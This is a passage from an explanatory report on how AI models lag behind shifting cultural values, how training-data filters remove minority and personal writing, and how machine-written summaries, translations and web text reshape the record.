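share of change shown = distance the model moved the country / distance the surveys moved it

with both distances measured from the first survey to the last. The table gives the typical (median) share for the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction. If surveys moved such a country by 0.30 units, a model with a share of 0.45 would move it by only about 0.14.

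| Model | Average lag behind latest survey | Countries where the latest survey fitted best | Share of clear change shown | Reversals reproduced, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 0.45 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 0.58 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | About 57% | 0.68 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | About 57% | 0.56 | 1 |

The last column covers six countries that turned back towards an earlier position: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. With four models, that makes 24 cases. In seven of them, the model turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey. Some of these turns were tiny. Claude's turn for Zimbabwe came at the right time but covered only 19% of the real distance. Four cases remained when the researchers also required the model to cover at least half the real distance.

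The models also showed more change in the four most stable countries than the surveys did. This suggests that the models partly apply a general story in which societies become more secular and tolerant. To check, the team shuffled the order of each model's changes from one period to the next. If a model's answers reflected when a country had changed, those changes should match the surveys better in their original order than in a shuffled one. Only Gemini passed every version of this check.

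The lag is the least secure of these results. It can't be negative, because no survey exists after the latest one for a model to match. A model that guessed at random around a country's latest position would therefore show some lag, and the models' average errors were larger than the movement per decade that the researchers required to count a country as changing. The shortfall in movement is harder to attribute to random error, which would tend to make a model's path longer. If the lag is real, it adds to the age of the surveys. For a country last surveyed in 2018, a lag of 4.5 to 7 years would mean that a user in late 2026 gets a picture about 13 to 16 years old.

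Daryani and colleagues call the general pattern "temporal flattening" and acknowledge its limits. The map's two axes leave out most of a culture, and surveys several years apart miss whatever happened in between. The models may also have learned more about the past than their questionnaire answers show, and how far to trust such tests is a separate question. National averages can also miss changes in a tradition, since the Ju/'hoansi could replace every meat-sharing with a tea and sugar party without changing any country's position on the map.

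### The same question in two different years

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) looked at single questions instead of a country's overall position. Its dataset has 10,360 pairs drawn from two international surveys, covering 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Each pair has the same question, asked in the same country in an earlier and a later year. Six models had to predict the full spread of answers for both years.

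To measure how far opinion moved, the researchers took account of the order of the options, so that a shift from "very bad" to "very good" counts for more than a shift to "fairly bad". For a question with *K* options, the distance between the two years is

*W* = (1 / (*K* − 1)) × Σ |*F*old(*k*) − *F*new(*k*)|

where *F*(*k*) is the share of people who chose option *k* or an earlier one, and the sum leaves out the last option, where the share is always 100%. In Bangladesh, for example, 1.0% of people thought army rule very good in 1996 and 13.1% in 2018. The share who thought it at least fairly good rose from 6.8% to 39.0%, and the share who chose anything except "very bad" rose from 29.9% to 61.2%. The average of those three gaps is about 25 percentage points, so *W* is 0.25, a very large shift. Yet "very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, and a test that looked only at the most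 common answer would have found no change. Saha and colleagues report that this happens in 68.2% of the pairs where opinion moved. A growing minority is often the first sign that a value is changing, so such a test is a poor way to look for it.

For 80–87% of the pairs that changed, a model's two predictions were both closer to the same year's survey. Each prediction was closest to its own year's survey for only 9–15%. The researchers had dropped the quarter of questions and countries that each model knew least about, so a simple lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation. These results support the finding of flattening with a different measure and mostly different models, though the two studies share some survey data.

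### Keeping more than one date

Goody's published Bagre misled people because it stood alone. Collectors can avoid this in five steps.

1. *Record several versions.* Ask different people, and ask at least one of them twice. The headman of Biro needed only a few days to produce a much shorter Black Bagre. Ask everyone which parts nobody may change.
2. *Put a date, a place and names on each version.* Goody, in *The Ethnography of the Northern Territories of the Gold Coast*, did part of this in the 1950s by printing several Gonja histories separately, one as a chief's account and another under the name of the man who recorded it. For AI systems the details should go on every passage, because software often cuts documents into pieces and a date on the title page gets lost.
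3. *Record disagreement, including disagreement with the record.* The Tiv's objections belonged in the same file as the British lists. A right to correct a record works best here if a correction adds a dated version and leaves the old one in place.
4. *Set a date for the next visit.* Transcription is slow, so the visit can be short. Play the old recording to people and record what they say about it. If the team comes back every ten years, the newest version will be five years old on average. If nobody comes back, the archive should add a note, so that readers don't take the silence to mean that nothing changed.
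5. *Have the AI system give the date of its source in the answer.* It should use the past tense for old accounts and mention a later version if one exists.

In the invented fishing community, the record of one rule might look like this after fifty years.

| Recorded | Speaker and occasion | On giving wages to relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A widow, at home | She stopped giving to her late husband's brothers |
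| 1998 | An elder, in a wedding speech | Anyone with a wage must give to any relative who asks |
| 2016 | Two sisters, on the cannery bus | One gives to everyone; the other only for school fees and funerals |
| 2026 | A village meeting | Most agree that people may keep their first month's pay; four elders object |

A young worker who asks about a first wage could then hear what the 2026 meeting agreed, that four elders objected, and that an elder had stated a stricter rule in 1998. The widow had broken the rule 24 years before the wedding speech. Without her account, the table would suggest that everyone once obeyed it and that the young have lately relaxed it. The dates show when people said these things, but a custom may be much older than its first recording.

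Keeping several versions also costs more, and some people will want only one. A school needs a text to teach from, and a clan claiming land may fear that an opponent will quote whichever version suits him. Such a community could choose one version for a particular purpose and say so, while the archive keeps the rest under agreed access rules.

AI researchers have tested very little of this. The closest they have come to testing the fifth step is adding a year to the question they give a model. Daryani and colleagues found that naming the year of the latest survey did not bring answers closer to the survey's results, though this is a weak test because a question without a year is already about roughly the present. Saha and colleagues tried a much wider range of years and also found little overall benefit. Neither group gave the models dated records to consult. The first four steps come from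 fieldwork and archives, and there seems to be no published test of whether they help a model describe how a community's values have changed.

Such a test would be cheap. Researchers could have a model search a single undated summary of the wage rule, and then have the same model search the four dated versions. Each time, they would ask what the rule was in 1998, what it is now and who disagrees. People from the community would mark the answers without knowing which records the model had used.

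## Building a training corpus and seeing what the filters remove

In the invented fishing community, one of the two sisters on the cannery bus gives her relatives money only for school fees and funerals. Suppose she explains why in a blog post. The post is good evidence that a value is changing, and nobody has to tape or transcribe it. But before a model can learn from it, the post has to get through the programs developers use to download web pages, extract the text, guess its language, delete copies, throw out pages with banned words and score the rest for quality. Developers then decide how much of each source to use. The post can drop out at almost any point, usually without any human having read it.

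Developers have good reason to filter web text, because much of it is spam, menus, privacy notices and pornography, and models usually do better on standard tests when they train on a well-chosen fraction of it. But a program that sorts billions of pages has to rely on rough signs of quality, and those signs also depend on who wrote the page and what it is about.

### From web page to text

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2008. Its crawler skips pages that sites ask it not to collect in their robots.txt files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites and found that 9.5% blocked this crawler. They also found that 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets assessed by a ratings site blocked OpenAI's crawler. The figure was 58.0% for politically neutral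 outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. Outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked it far more often than those rated low (55.4% against 3.7%).

If careful outlets withdraw and partisan ones stay, the corpus becomes more partisan without anyone intending it. FineWeb is a large, cleaned English corpus that the company Hugging Face made from Common Crawl. Outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of its 2020 text but only 0.26% of its 2025 text, while the share from hyperpartisan sources on both sides grew. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti couldn't show how much of this change blocking caused. The sister has little control over whether her blog blocks crawlers, because the company that hosts it usually writes the robots.txt file for all its users.

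Next, software strips out layout, menus and pictures. Many programs also drop readers' comments, where her cousins might have answered her. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed text from which page numbers, licence statements and document preambles were deleted. A preamble may be the only place where a folklorist wrote down who told a story and when.

### Guessing the language and deleting copies

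A language identifier estimates the probability that a page is in a given language, such as English, mostly from short sequences of letters. Developers keep pages whose probability is above a cut-off. According to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), these programs are unreliable for minority dialects and small languages.

Language identifiers also make mistakes with English. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves. They used these descriptions to identify each site's topic and, where they could, its country and the creator's occupation. They then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. One identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Asian pages still had the lowest English scores after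 the team adjusted for topic and length. Some were in English but full of local names, and others mixed languages or included translations. Every page in the study had already passed one English test, so the true losses are probably larger. If the sister quotes her grandmother at length in the grandmother's language, an English filter may reject her post, and the post may also contain too much English to be included in a corpus for any other language.

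Developers delete copies because repeated text wastes computing and makes a model more likely to recite it, including people's phone numbers. To find near-copies, a program can compare the sets of five-word sequences on two pages, *A* and *B*:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The top of the fraction counts the sequences that both pages contain, and the bottom counts those that at least one contains. If the overlap is above a threshold such as 0.75, the program keeps only one page. Two 1,000-word versions of a folktale might differ only in the last 50 words, where the hunter who hid his meat is shamed in one version and gets away with it in the other. They share 946 sequences out of 1,046, an overlap of 0.90, so the program treats them as copies and may discard either ending. Nobody knows how often this happens, because published audits have mostly looked at filters rather than this step.

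### Banned words

C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from a 2019 crawl, leaves out every page that contains a word on a list of sexual and offensive terms. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. The filter removed about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million), but 37% of those that a classifier labelled as African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604).

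The 37% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the classifier was often wrong. Three native speakers checked a sample of its choices. Even in the group where they agreed with it most, they found features of the variety in only 45% of the texts. Many of the others consisted of search terms and rappers' names. The list also worked partly as intended, removing many texts that the native speakers thought offensive or stereotyped.

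*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested two word lists and two classifiers for toxic language on sentences from about 100,000 English web pages. It compared groups only within the sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so its rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary text. Within that set, the list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It also flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, while one of the classifiers flagged 0.4% of them. The other list, of slurs, flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often than those mentioning cisgender people. The groups removed most often therefore depend heavily on which filter a developer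 picks.

Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an error rate for ordinary pages. The students thought some advertisements for sex workers should go because they demeaned the women, and others should stay because removing them would leave sex workers unrepresented. A word list can't take such reasons into account, and it removes the sister's whole post if she swears once at her uncle.

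### What counts as good writing

For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI trained a quality filter to tell Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. A filter of this kind gives each page a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ measures how often word or phrase *i* appears on the page, *w*ᵢ is the weight the filter has learned for it, and *b* is a constant. Words typical of the model texts get positive weights, so a page scores well if its wording resembles theirs, whether or not the page is true or useful.

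Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Across 968 schools, articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored modestly higher. The average score rose by one percentage point with each doubling of local home values, or with each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. All the factors together explained only 14% of the differences between schools.

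The subject of an article mattered much more. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The filter scored reliable and unreliable news outlets about the same, and it gave Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower scores than prize-winning non-fiction. The penalty on "I" and "you" may matter most for values, because people tend to use those words when they give advice or explain what they did.

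Lucy and colleagues found that other quality filters also selected largely by topic. When they kept only the top tenth of pages, as scored by a filter trained on Reddit links, 43% of game developers' pages survived. When they removed the bottom tenth instead, they lost 31% of home inspectors' pages. A filter trained on Wikipedia removed about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama", twice the overall rate, though such pages seem likely to contain views on raising children. Unexpectedly, nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and a country's scores had no significant link to its wealth.

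Deas and colleagues later compared how 16 filters, including language and toxicity filters, scored African American Language and White Mainstream English. Thirteen scored the African American Language texts lower. Length may explain part of the gap, because those texts were about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues had found that most filters score longer pages higher. In a second test, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of African American conversation than song lyrics or tweets. But few such transcripts are online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. This fits linguists' finding that ordinary talk is rarely recorded.

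### Filters that learn from a model's grades

Newer filters are trained on grades given by a language model. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an openly released model, describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu with such a filter. Llama 3 70B graded 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to imitate those grades and scored the rest of FineWeb. Hugging Face kept only pages that scored at least 3, which removed about 92% of the text. By Deas and colleagues' count, African American Language made up about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop.

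Filters that score web pages for educational value partly measure whether a page is written like Wikipedia. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to reword 100,000 FineWeb pages as encyclopedia text without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. About 6% of pages went from rejected to accepted. Two similar filters from another developer reacted more strongly on average. The rewording may also have made some pages clearer, so style may not account for the whole increase.

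The grades also seem generous. Students using the same rules graded 100 of the pages 0.77 lower on average than a Llama model did, though the researchers had picked pages on which rewording made an unusually large difference.

This probably affects how a model learns about a value. An encyclopedia-style statement that wage earners in the community support their relatives could pass the filter, while the sister's account of refusing her uncle fails. The model would then learn the rule without her reasons for limiting it.

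### English standards in other languages

Developers also apply such filters to other languages. *propella-1* (2026) reports that pages in six European languages differ a good deal in quality and commercial content even after identical processing, so one cut-off can be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. A filter built on English grades might also discard local culture.

The best evidence against this comes from *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, in which Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) machine-translated about five million pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with English filters. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text and used it to pick the top tenth of pages in each language. Finally, they compared models trained on those pages with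 models trained on text chosen by a filter that had learned from examples in many languages.

Adapting the English filter caused no measurable loss of cultural knowledge on two tests, INCLUDE, which uses questions from local exams, and CulturalBench, which covers customs in particular countries. On INCLUDE, in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese, the adapted filter led to an average score of 36.0%, against 35.3% for the comparison filter. On the easier half of CulturalBench, the scores were 61.6% and 61.4%. On a wider set of INCLUDE languages, small models trained on the filtered text did slightly better than models trained on text that had not been through such a filter.

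These tests could have detected a large drop in factual knowledge, such as what people eat at a festival, but not a change in what a model advises when someone asks about money and cousins. The results for single countries are also very coarse. Brazil's scores of 36% and 40% seem to differ by one answer out of 25. The models tested on CulturalBench had trained on 9.5 trillion pieces of text before they saw 63 billion filtered ones, less than 1% as many, so they could have learned the customs earlier. The researchers limit their conclusion to the adaptation, which adds no bias "provided the base English classifier and embedding models are unbiased". The school newspapers and the Wikipedia experiment give reasons to doubt that English filters are unbiased.

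### How 2% becomes 0.55%

Differences in pass rates multiply from one filter to the next. Suppose a group writes 2% of a million web pages. The language identifier keeps 80% of the group's pages and 98% of everyone else's. The quality filter then keeps 5% of the group's remaining pages and 15% of the others. The group's share of the pages falls from 2% to about 0.55%.

| | The group | Everyone else | Group's share |
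|---|---|---|---|
| Pages collected | 20,000 | 980,000 | 2.00% |
| After language identification | 16,000 | 960,400 | 1.64% |
| After the quality filter | 800 | 144,060 | 0.55% |

If *s* is the group's share at the start, and *r* and *q* are the fractions of the group's pages and of other pages that pass all the filters, its final share is

*s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *q*)

Here *r* is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 and *q* is 0.98 × 0.15 = 0.147. A developer can use the formula to decide which step to repair. The final share would rise to only 0.68% if the language identifier passed both groups at the same rate, but to 1.64% if the quality filter did.

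Auditors usually test each filter alone, as Lucy and colleagues did, but multiplying the separate pass rates can misstate how many pages survive a real pipeline. The group's pages that the language filter keeps as English may be the ones most like everyone else's. If so, more than 5% of them would pass the quality filter.

As a last step, developers can also weight the sources to change their shares of the training data. For GPT-3, OpenAI used its Wikipedia text more than three times over but less than half of its filtered web text. This weighting favours the people who write in the sources used most. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked corpus, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of web domains supplied 75% of the documents. A developer could also give extra weight to a small collection assembled by a community, though a model trained too often on the same few pages starts to memorise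 them.

### Something about everything

A group whose share falls to 0.55% can still have a lot of text in a very large corpus. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) labelled 30.9 billion documents from FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2, by 14 cultural topics, several of them about values, and 19 world regions. All 266 combinations had at least 50 documents. An earlier version of the analysis, which used only about a fiftieth of the English text, had found nothing on any topic for the Caribbean. That gap disappeared when the team used the full corpus, so auditors who work from samples should be cautious about declaring a culture missing.

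But the amount of evidence differed between regions by a factor of more than a hundred. Coverage was even thinner for some languages in some countries, with 546 Chichewa pages from Malawi compared with 1.33 billion English pages from Britain. In about a third of the language-and-country groups, more than half of the documents came from a single web domain, so one missionary site or translated shopping portal can supply most of the text used to represent a people.

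Fifty documents is also a very low bar. If FineWeb-Edu's filter removed its usual 92% from a group of that size, four would remain.

The labels are also rough. The team used web addresses to identify regions, which worked for only 25.6% of documents. A page about Jamaican weddings on a ".com" site may have no region, and a Jamaican web address doesn't prove that a Jamaican wrote the page. The topic labels are even less reliable. In a sample of 85 topics, only 22.4% of the automatic labels matched the ones two human annotators had settled on. The finding that no broad region is empty is fairly secure, because it depends mainly on counting documents. To establish which values those documents express, people would need to read them.

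### Losing pages and losing values

The audits of word lists and quality filters counted or scored text. None tested a trained model's output on moral questions, and a model can still learn a value after filters remove much of the text that expresses it.

Suppose that 600 of the group's 20,000 pages discuss what a wage earner owes relatives. Of these, 500 state the rule that one must always give, and 100 question it. The language identifier keeps 80% of each kind. The table compares two quality filters. One keeps 5% of each kind. The other keeps 6% of the pages that state the rule, which are mostly formal, and 1% of the pages that question it, which are mostly personal.

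| | Before filtering | Same rate for both | Formal pages pass more easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the rule | 500 | 20 | 24 |
| Question the rule | 100 | 4 | About 1 |
| Total | 600 | 24 | About 25 |

When the filters pass both kinds of page at the same rate, they remove 96% of the text, but one in six of the remaining pages still questions the rule. When they pass formal pages more often, slightly more text survives, but almost none of it questions the rule. An auditor who counted only the group's pages would rate the second result slightly better.

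A model can learn a group's value without the group's own pages if other people hold the same value and write about it at length, or if outsiders describe it, as anthropologists did for Ju/'hoan meat-sharing. Some of the missing pages are spam, or belong to people who are glad that no model trained on them.

Text can also survive the filters without representing anybody. Annotators thought 51% of the C4 documents in which they found features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to have a human author, and some came from companies imitating the variety to sell things. Adding more such pages would raise the count of African American Language documents but make the corpus worse.

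To show that a filter removes values, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the filter and then ask both for advice. The closest results concern knowledge. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on an image-text dataset, cites a finding by Pouget and colleagues that keeping only English image captions weakened a model's cultural understanding even as its scores on Western-centred tests rose. A filter can therefore do cultural harm that the usual tests miss. Together with the null result from Sabolčec and colleagues, this finding suggests that the harm depends on the filter. Filters plausibly also change the values in a model's answers, but the audits do not prove it.

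### A finding aid for a corpus

Archivists have long had to explain what they kept and what they rejected. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, argue that pretraining corpora work as informal archives. Developers who filter pages are doing what archivists call appraisal, or deciding what to keep, usually with a program and to raise test scores. Other developers who reuse the corpus inherit those decisions. For example, researchers made BookCorpus, a set of self-published books, for a project that linked text with images. Google later used it to train the language model BERT, and copies still circulate although its makers have stopped distributing it. A corpus can even hold the only copy of a deleted web page.

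The comparison with archives has limits, because a document that an archive turns away may be shredded, whereas a page that fails a filter normally stays on the web. But most corpora lack the provenance that an archive would record, so their users often can't tell who wrote a passage or why.

Desai and colleagues compare four corpora. OpenAI never released WebText, the corpus behind GPT-2, and published little about it beyond a list of its most common domains. The Pile's creators explained many of their choices, but the corpus was taken offline after a copyright complaint about its books. More than a thousand researchers helped build ROOTS, which covers 59 languages and has a public search tool. The Allen Institute for AI published the code for Dolma and explained many of its decisions. Large corpora can have decent documentation, as ROOTS and Dolma show, but OpenAI trained an influential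 model without it.

An archive's *finding aid* is a guide to what a collection contains, where it came from and how it is arranged. Desai and colleagues want something similar for corpora, with the dates and versions of the data, the reasons for leaving material out, and tools for searching the text and finding passages in their original setting. For a record of values, a useful one would contain:

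- the sources, with crawl dates, the weight given to each, and the large sites that refused;
- every filter in order, with its version, its cut-off, and the word list or model texts behind it;
- the number of pages before and after each step, by language, region and kind of writing, such as advice, fiction or news;
- a random sample of rejected pages from each step, with comments from people who know the communities concerned;
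- the web address and date of each passage, its author where known, and any terms the community attached;
- known gaps, such as "almost no conversation" or "one domain supplies most of the Chichewa text";
- a way to search the corpus, and someone to contact about corrections and removals.

The counts and the rejected pages would be the most useful additions, because anybody could then fill in the attrition table for a real group and check whether the filters had removed its dissenters' writing along with its spam. Relatedly, Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers who release a word list should also publish how often it flags text about different groups. Communities could also help write the rules. Desai and colleagues think it is feasible to ask people what should count as toxic or good text even for very large corpora, because a program can then apply their criteria to every page.

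Some of this conflicts with privacy and consent. A public search tool could lead strangers to a sacred song or to the sister's complaint about her uncle, and a sample of rejected pages would republish text that a filter may have removed for good reason. Archives deal with this by describing restricted material without showing it, and corpus builders could do the same. Commercial secrecy is a harder problem, because the companies behind the most widely used models rarely say what is in their corpora. Nearly all the audits described here used open corpora or rebuilt filters, so it is unknown how far their results apply to the largest commercial models.

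## Letting AI systems summarise, rewrite and translate the record

A page that gets through every filter can still go unread, because people increasingly read an AI system's account of the page instead. Suppose a search tool holds all four dated records of the fishing community's rule about wages, and a young worker asks what to do with a first month's pay. The tool might answer, "People here traditionally share their wages with relatives, although attitudes are changing." Nothing in that answer is false, but it leaves out what the worker wanted to know, which is that the meeting agreed people may keep their first month's pay. It also leaves out the widow, the sister's exception for school fees and funerals, and the four elders who objected in 2026.

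AI systems come between readers and the record in at least five ways.

| Use | What the system chooses | What the reader no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Search summary | Which pages to use and which claims to repeat | The pages, their dates and their disagreements |
| Encyclopedia article | The facts, their order and their wording | Whether anyone who knows the subject checked it |
| Translation | One word where several were possible | The original term, such as a name for a kind of cousin |
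| Rewritten training text | New wording for a page that a model will learn from | The author's own way of putting it |
| Writing assistant | The next few words | What the writer would have written alone |

### Many pages, one answer

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied the claims are that people meet when they ask language models instead of searching the web. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Most topics were people and events from 12 countries. A model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The score for a topic is

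*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group *i*. Suppose a hundred answers about what a wage earner owes relatives each make one claim. If the answers are spread evenly over ten claims, *D* is 10. If 91 of them repeat the usual rule and nine other claims appear once each, *D* is only about 1.6, although all ten claims are still there.

Newer models generally scored higher for variety than older ones, with the largest jumps in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. This is evidence against the common belief that models' answers are becoming steadily more alike. But no model matched a plain Google search for the topic's name. The search results, up to 40 per topic, scored 3,110 on average, while GPT-5, the best model, scored 2,621. Models also gave more varied answers when they could consult search results, which added about 657 points to a typical score of 940.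 The gain was largest for topics with varied search results, such as American ones. The researchers had searched from the United States.

Small models scored higher than large ones, but some of their variety may have been error, because the score counts false claims as well as true ones. Few people read 40 web pages or ask a question 200 times, so the scores describe what a whole population might encounter rather than what one reader does.

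For eight countries, the team also checked whether the models' claims appeared in English Wikipedia or the local-language edition. For five of them, the answers reflected a significantly wider range of claims from the English edition than from the local one, and the reverse was true for none. All the requests were in English, so someone who asks in the local language may get a different mix.

*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) cites experiments in which search improved models' scores on cultural facts. But people did not judge that the models' open-ended answers showed any more familiarity with the culture, and stereotypes sometimes increased.

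A model may also be able to give many answers but keep giving the same few. For *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar asked ten models, the newest from December 2025, to write about well-known people in six professions, and repeated each request 100 times. Every time Llama 4 was asked for an article about a physicist, it wrote about Stephen Hawking. Ten answers to the same request contained on average between 1.9 and 4 different valid names, depending on the model. In each profession, all ten models together named at most 24% of the people on Wikipedia's list.

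Users could get more variety by asking for it. Following up nine times with "Can you suggest a different person?" typically produced 83 more names across all the requests than asking the original question ten times. Some weaker models gave wrong answers when pushed for variety, and one small model had named Aristotle as a woman philosopher even before being pushed. Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often what people need. They tested only famous names and mathematical proofs, so it is a guess that advice follows the same pattern. If it does, most young workers will not hear the widow's view, because few people ask the same system for a second opinion.

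### Wikipedias that few speakers wrote

Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and anybody can add to them. Roughly 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlanders contributed to its edition over two decades. Outsiders who didn't know the language wrote nearly everything, at first with experimental translation programs and later with tools such as Google Translate. Much of it was nonsense, and the only active administrator, Kenneth Wehr, who teaches Greenlandic in Denmark, had to keep finding and deleting it. Wikipedia has since closed the edition. The reasons given in the proposal to close it were the risk of harm to the language, the lack of real users and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland.

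The Greenlandic edition had unusually few speakers, but other editions have similar problems. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that volunteers working on editions in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the Inuktitut edition, more than two-thirds of the longer pages contained some machine-generated text.

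A Wikipedia edition can have a high share of machine-made articles without being a copy of the English one. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) compares how language editions present the same subjects. Its audit flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles as the work of bots or of Wikipedia's translation tool, compared with 7% or less in most European editions. But leaving out the flagged articles hardly changed the differences between editions. Swahili speakers may use the tool for a first draft and then correct it, whereas Greenlandic had almost nobody to make corrections.

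Bad translations return as training data because crawlers collect them along with everything else. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) audited the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used corpus in 101 languages. Only 42.2% of its roughly 144,000 pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations, often from websites that publish themselves automatically in dozens of languages, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew. A model that used this corpus would be trained on about seven machine-translated pages for every ten genuine ones, and would then probably translate more pages into the same poor Yiddish.

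Trond Trosterud, who works on the Sámi tools at Tromsø, told MIT Technology Review that Wikipedia "will be reflected in the AI models for these languages". Bad pages are much less certain to harm the languages themselves. Greenlanders learn Greenlandic at home, and a garbled article is unlikely to change how they talk to their children.

Smaller languages may be more exposed. In The Dial's *AI Won't Protect Endangered Languages* (2024), the linguist Ross Perlin discusses Seke, which has about 700 speakers from five villages in northern Nepal. Seke has no dictionary or agreed spelling, and it appears online only in an archive that Perlin is building with speakers. Perlin fears that if companies build models for such a language, the models could determine what counts as correct before its speakers have decided. This is an argument rather than a finding, but someone who grows up in New York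 with one Seke-speaking grandparent would have few ways to tell that a fluent model was wrong.

### How much of the web machines now write

Machine-written text has spread beyond neglected parts of Wikipedia to the wider web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of text. Since January 2025 the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest links from other sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals. Much of the web's first-hand writing about ordinary life is probably on sites like these.

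Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, arrived at a much lower figure. They found signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for pages only in English. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram. But Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes. In its simplest form the correction is

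true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *s* is the fraction of AI pages that the detector catches and *f* the fraction of human pages that it wrongly flags. Visokay and colleagues could estimate *f* from pages crawled before 2022, when hardly any text came from AI. It was 4.5% for pages only in English. On test texts written entirely by AI, *s* was about 72%. If such a detector flags 25% of pages, the true share is about 30%. Bestvater and colleagues seem to have set the detector more strictly, since it flagged only about 1% of ".com" pages from before ChatGPT. A stricter setting misses more AI text.

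Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT appeared. That figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center, which published the study.

Estimates for other languages are even weaker. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 17.0% for pages with no English, but their detector caught only 36% of the AI text in a multilingual test. A newer commercial version caught 71% of the same texts. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that no test covered. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer for Greenlandic or Yiddish, and the choice can double the estimate. Suppose a detector flags 8% of a language's pages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written pages. The true share is about 18% if the detector catches 36% of AI text, and about 9% if it catches 71%.

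Detectors are even less suited to judging a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Light editing may also be harder to detect than full authorship. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) finds regular statistical traces in text that a model wrote but not in text it edited. An archive that used a detector to reject stories could therefore lose genuine ones and still accept many that a model had edited.

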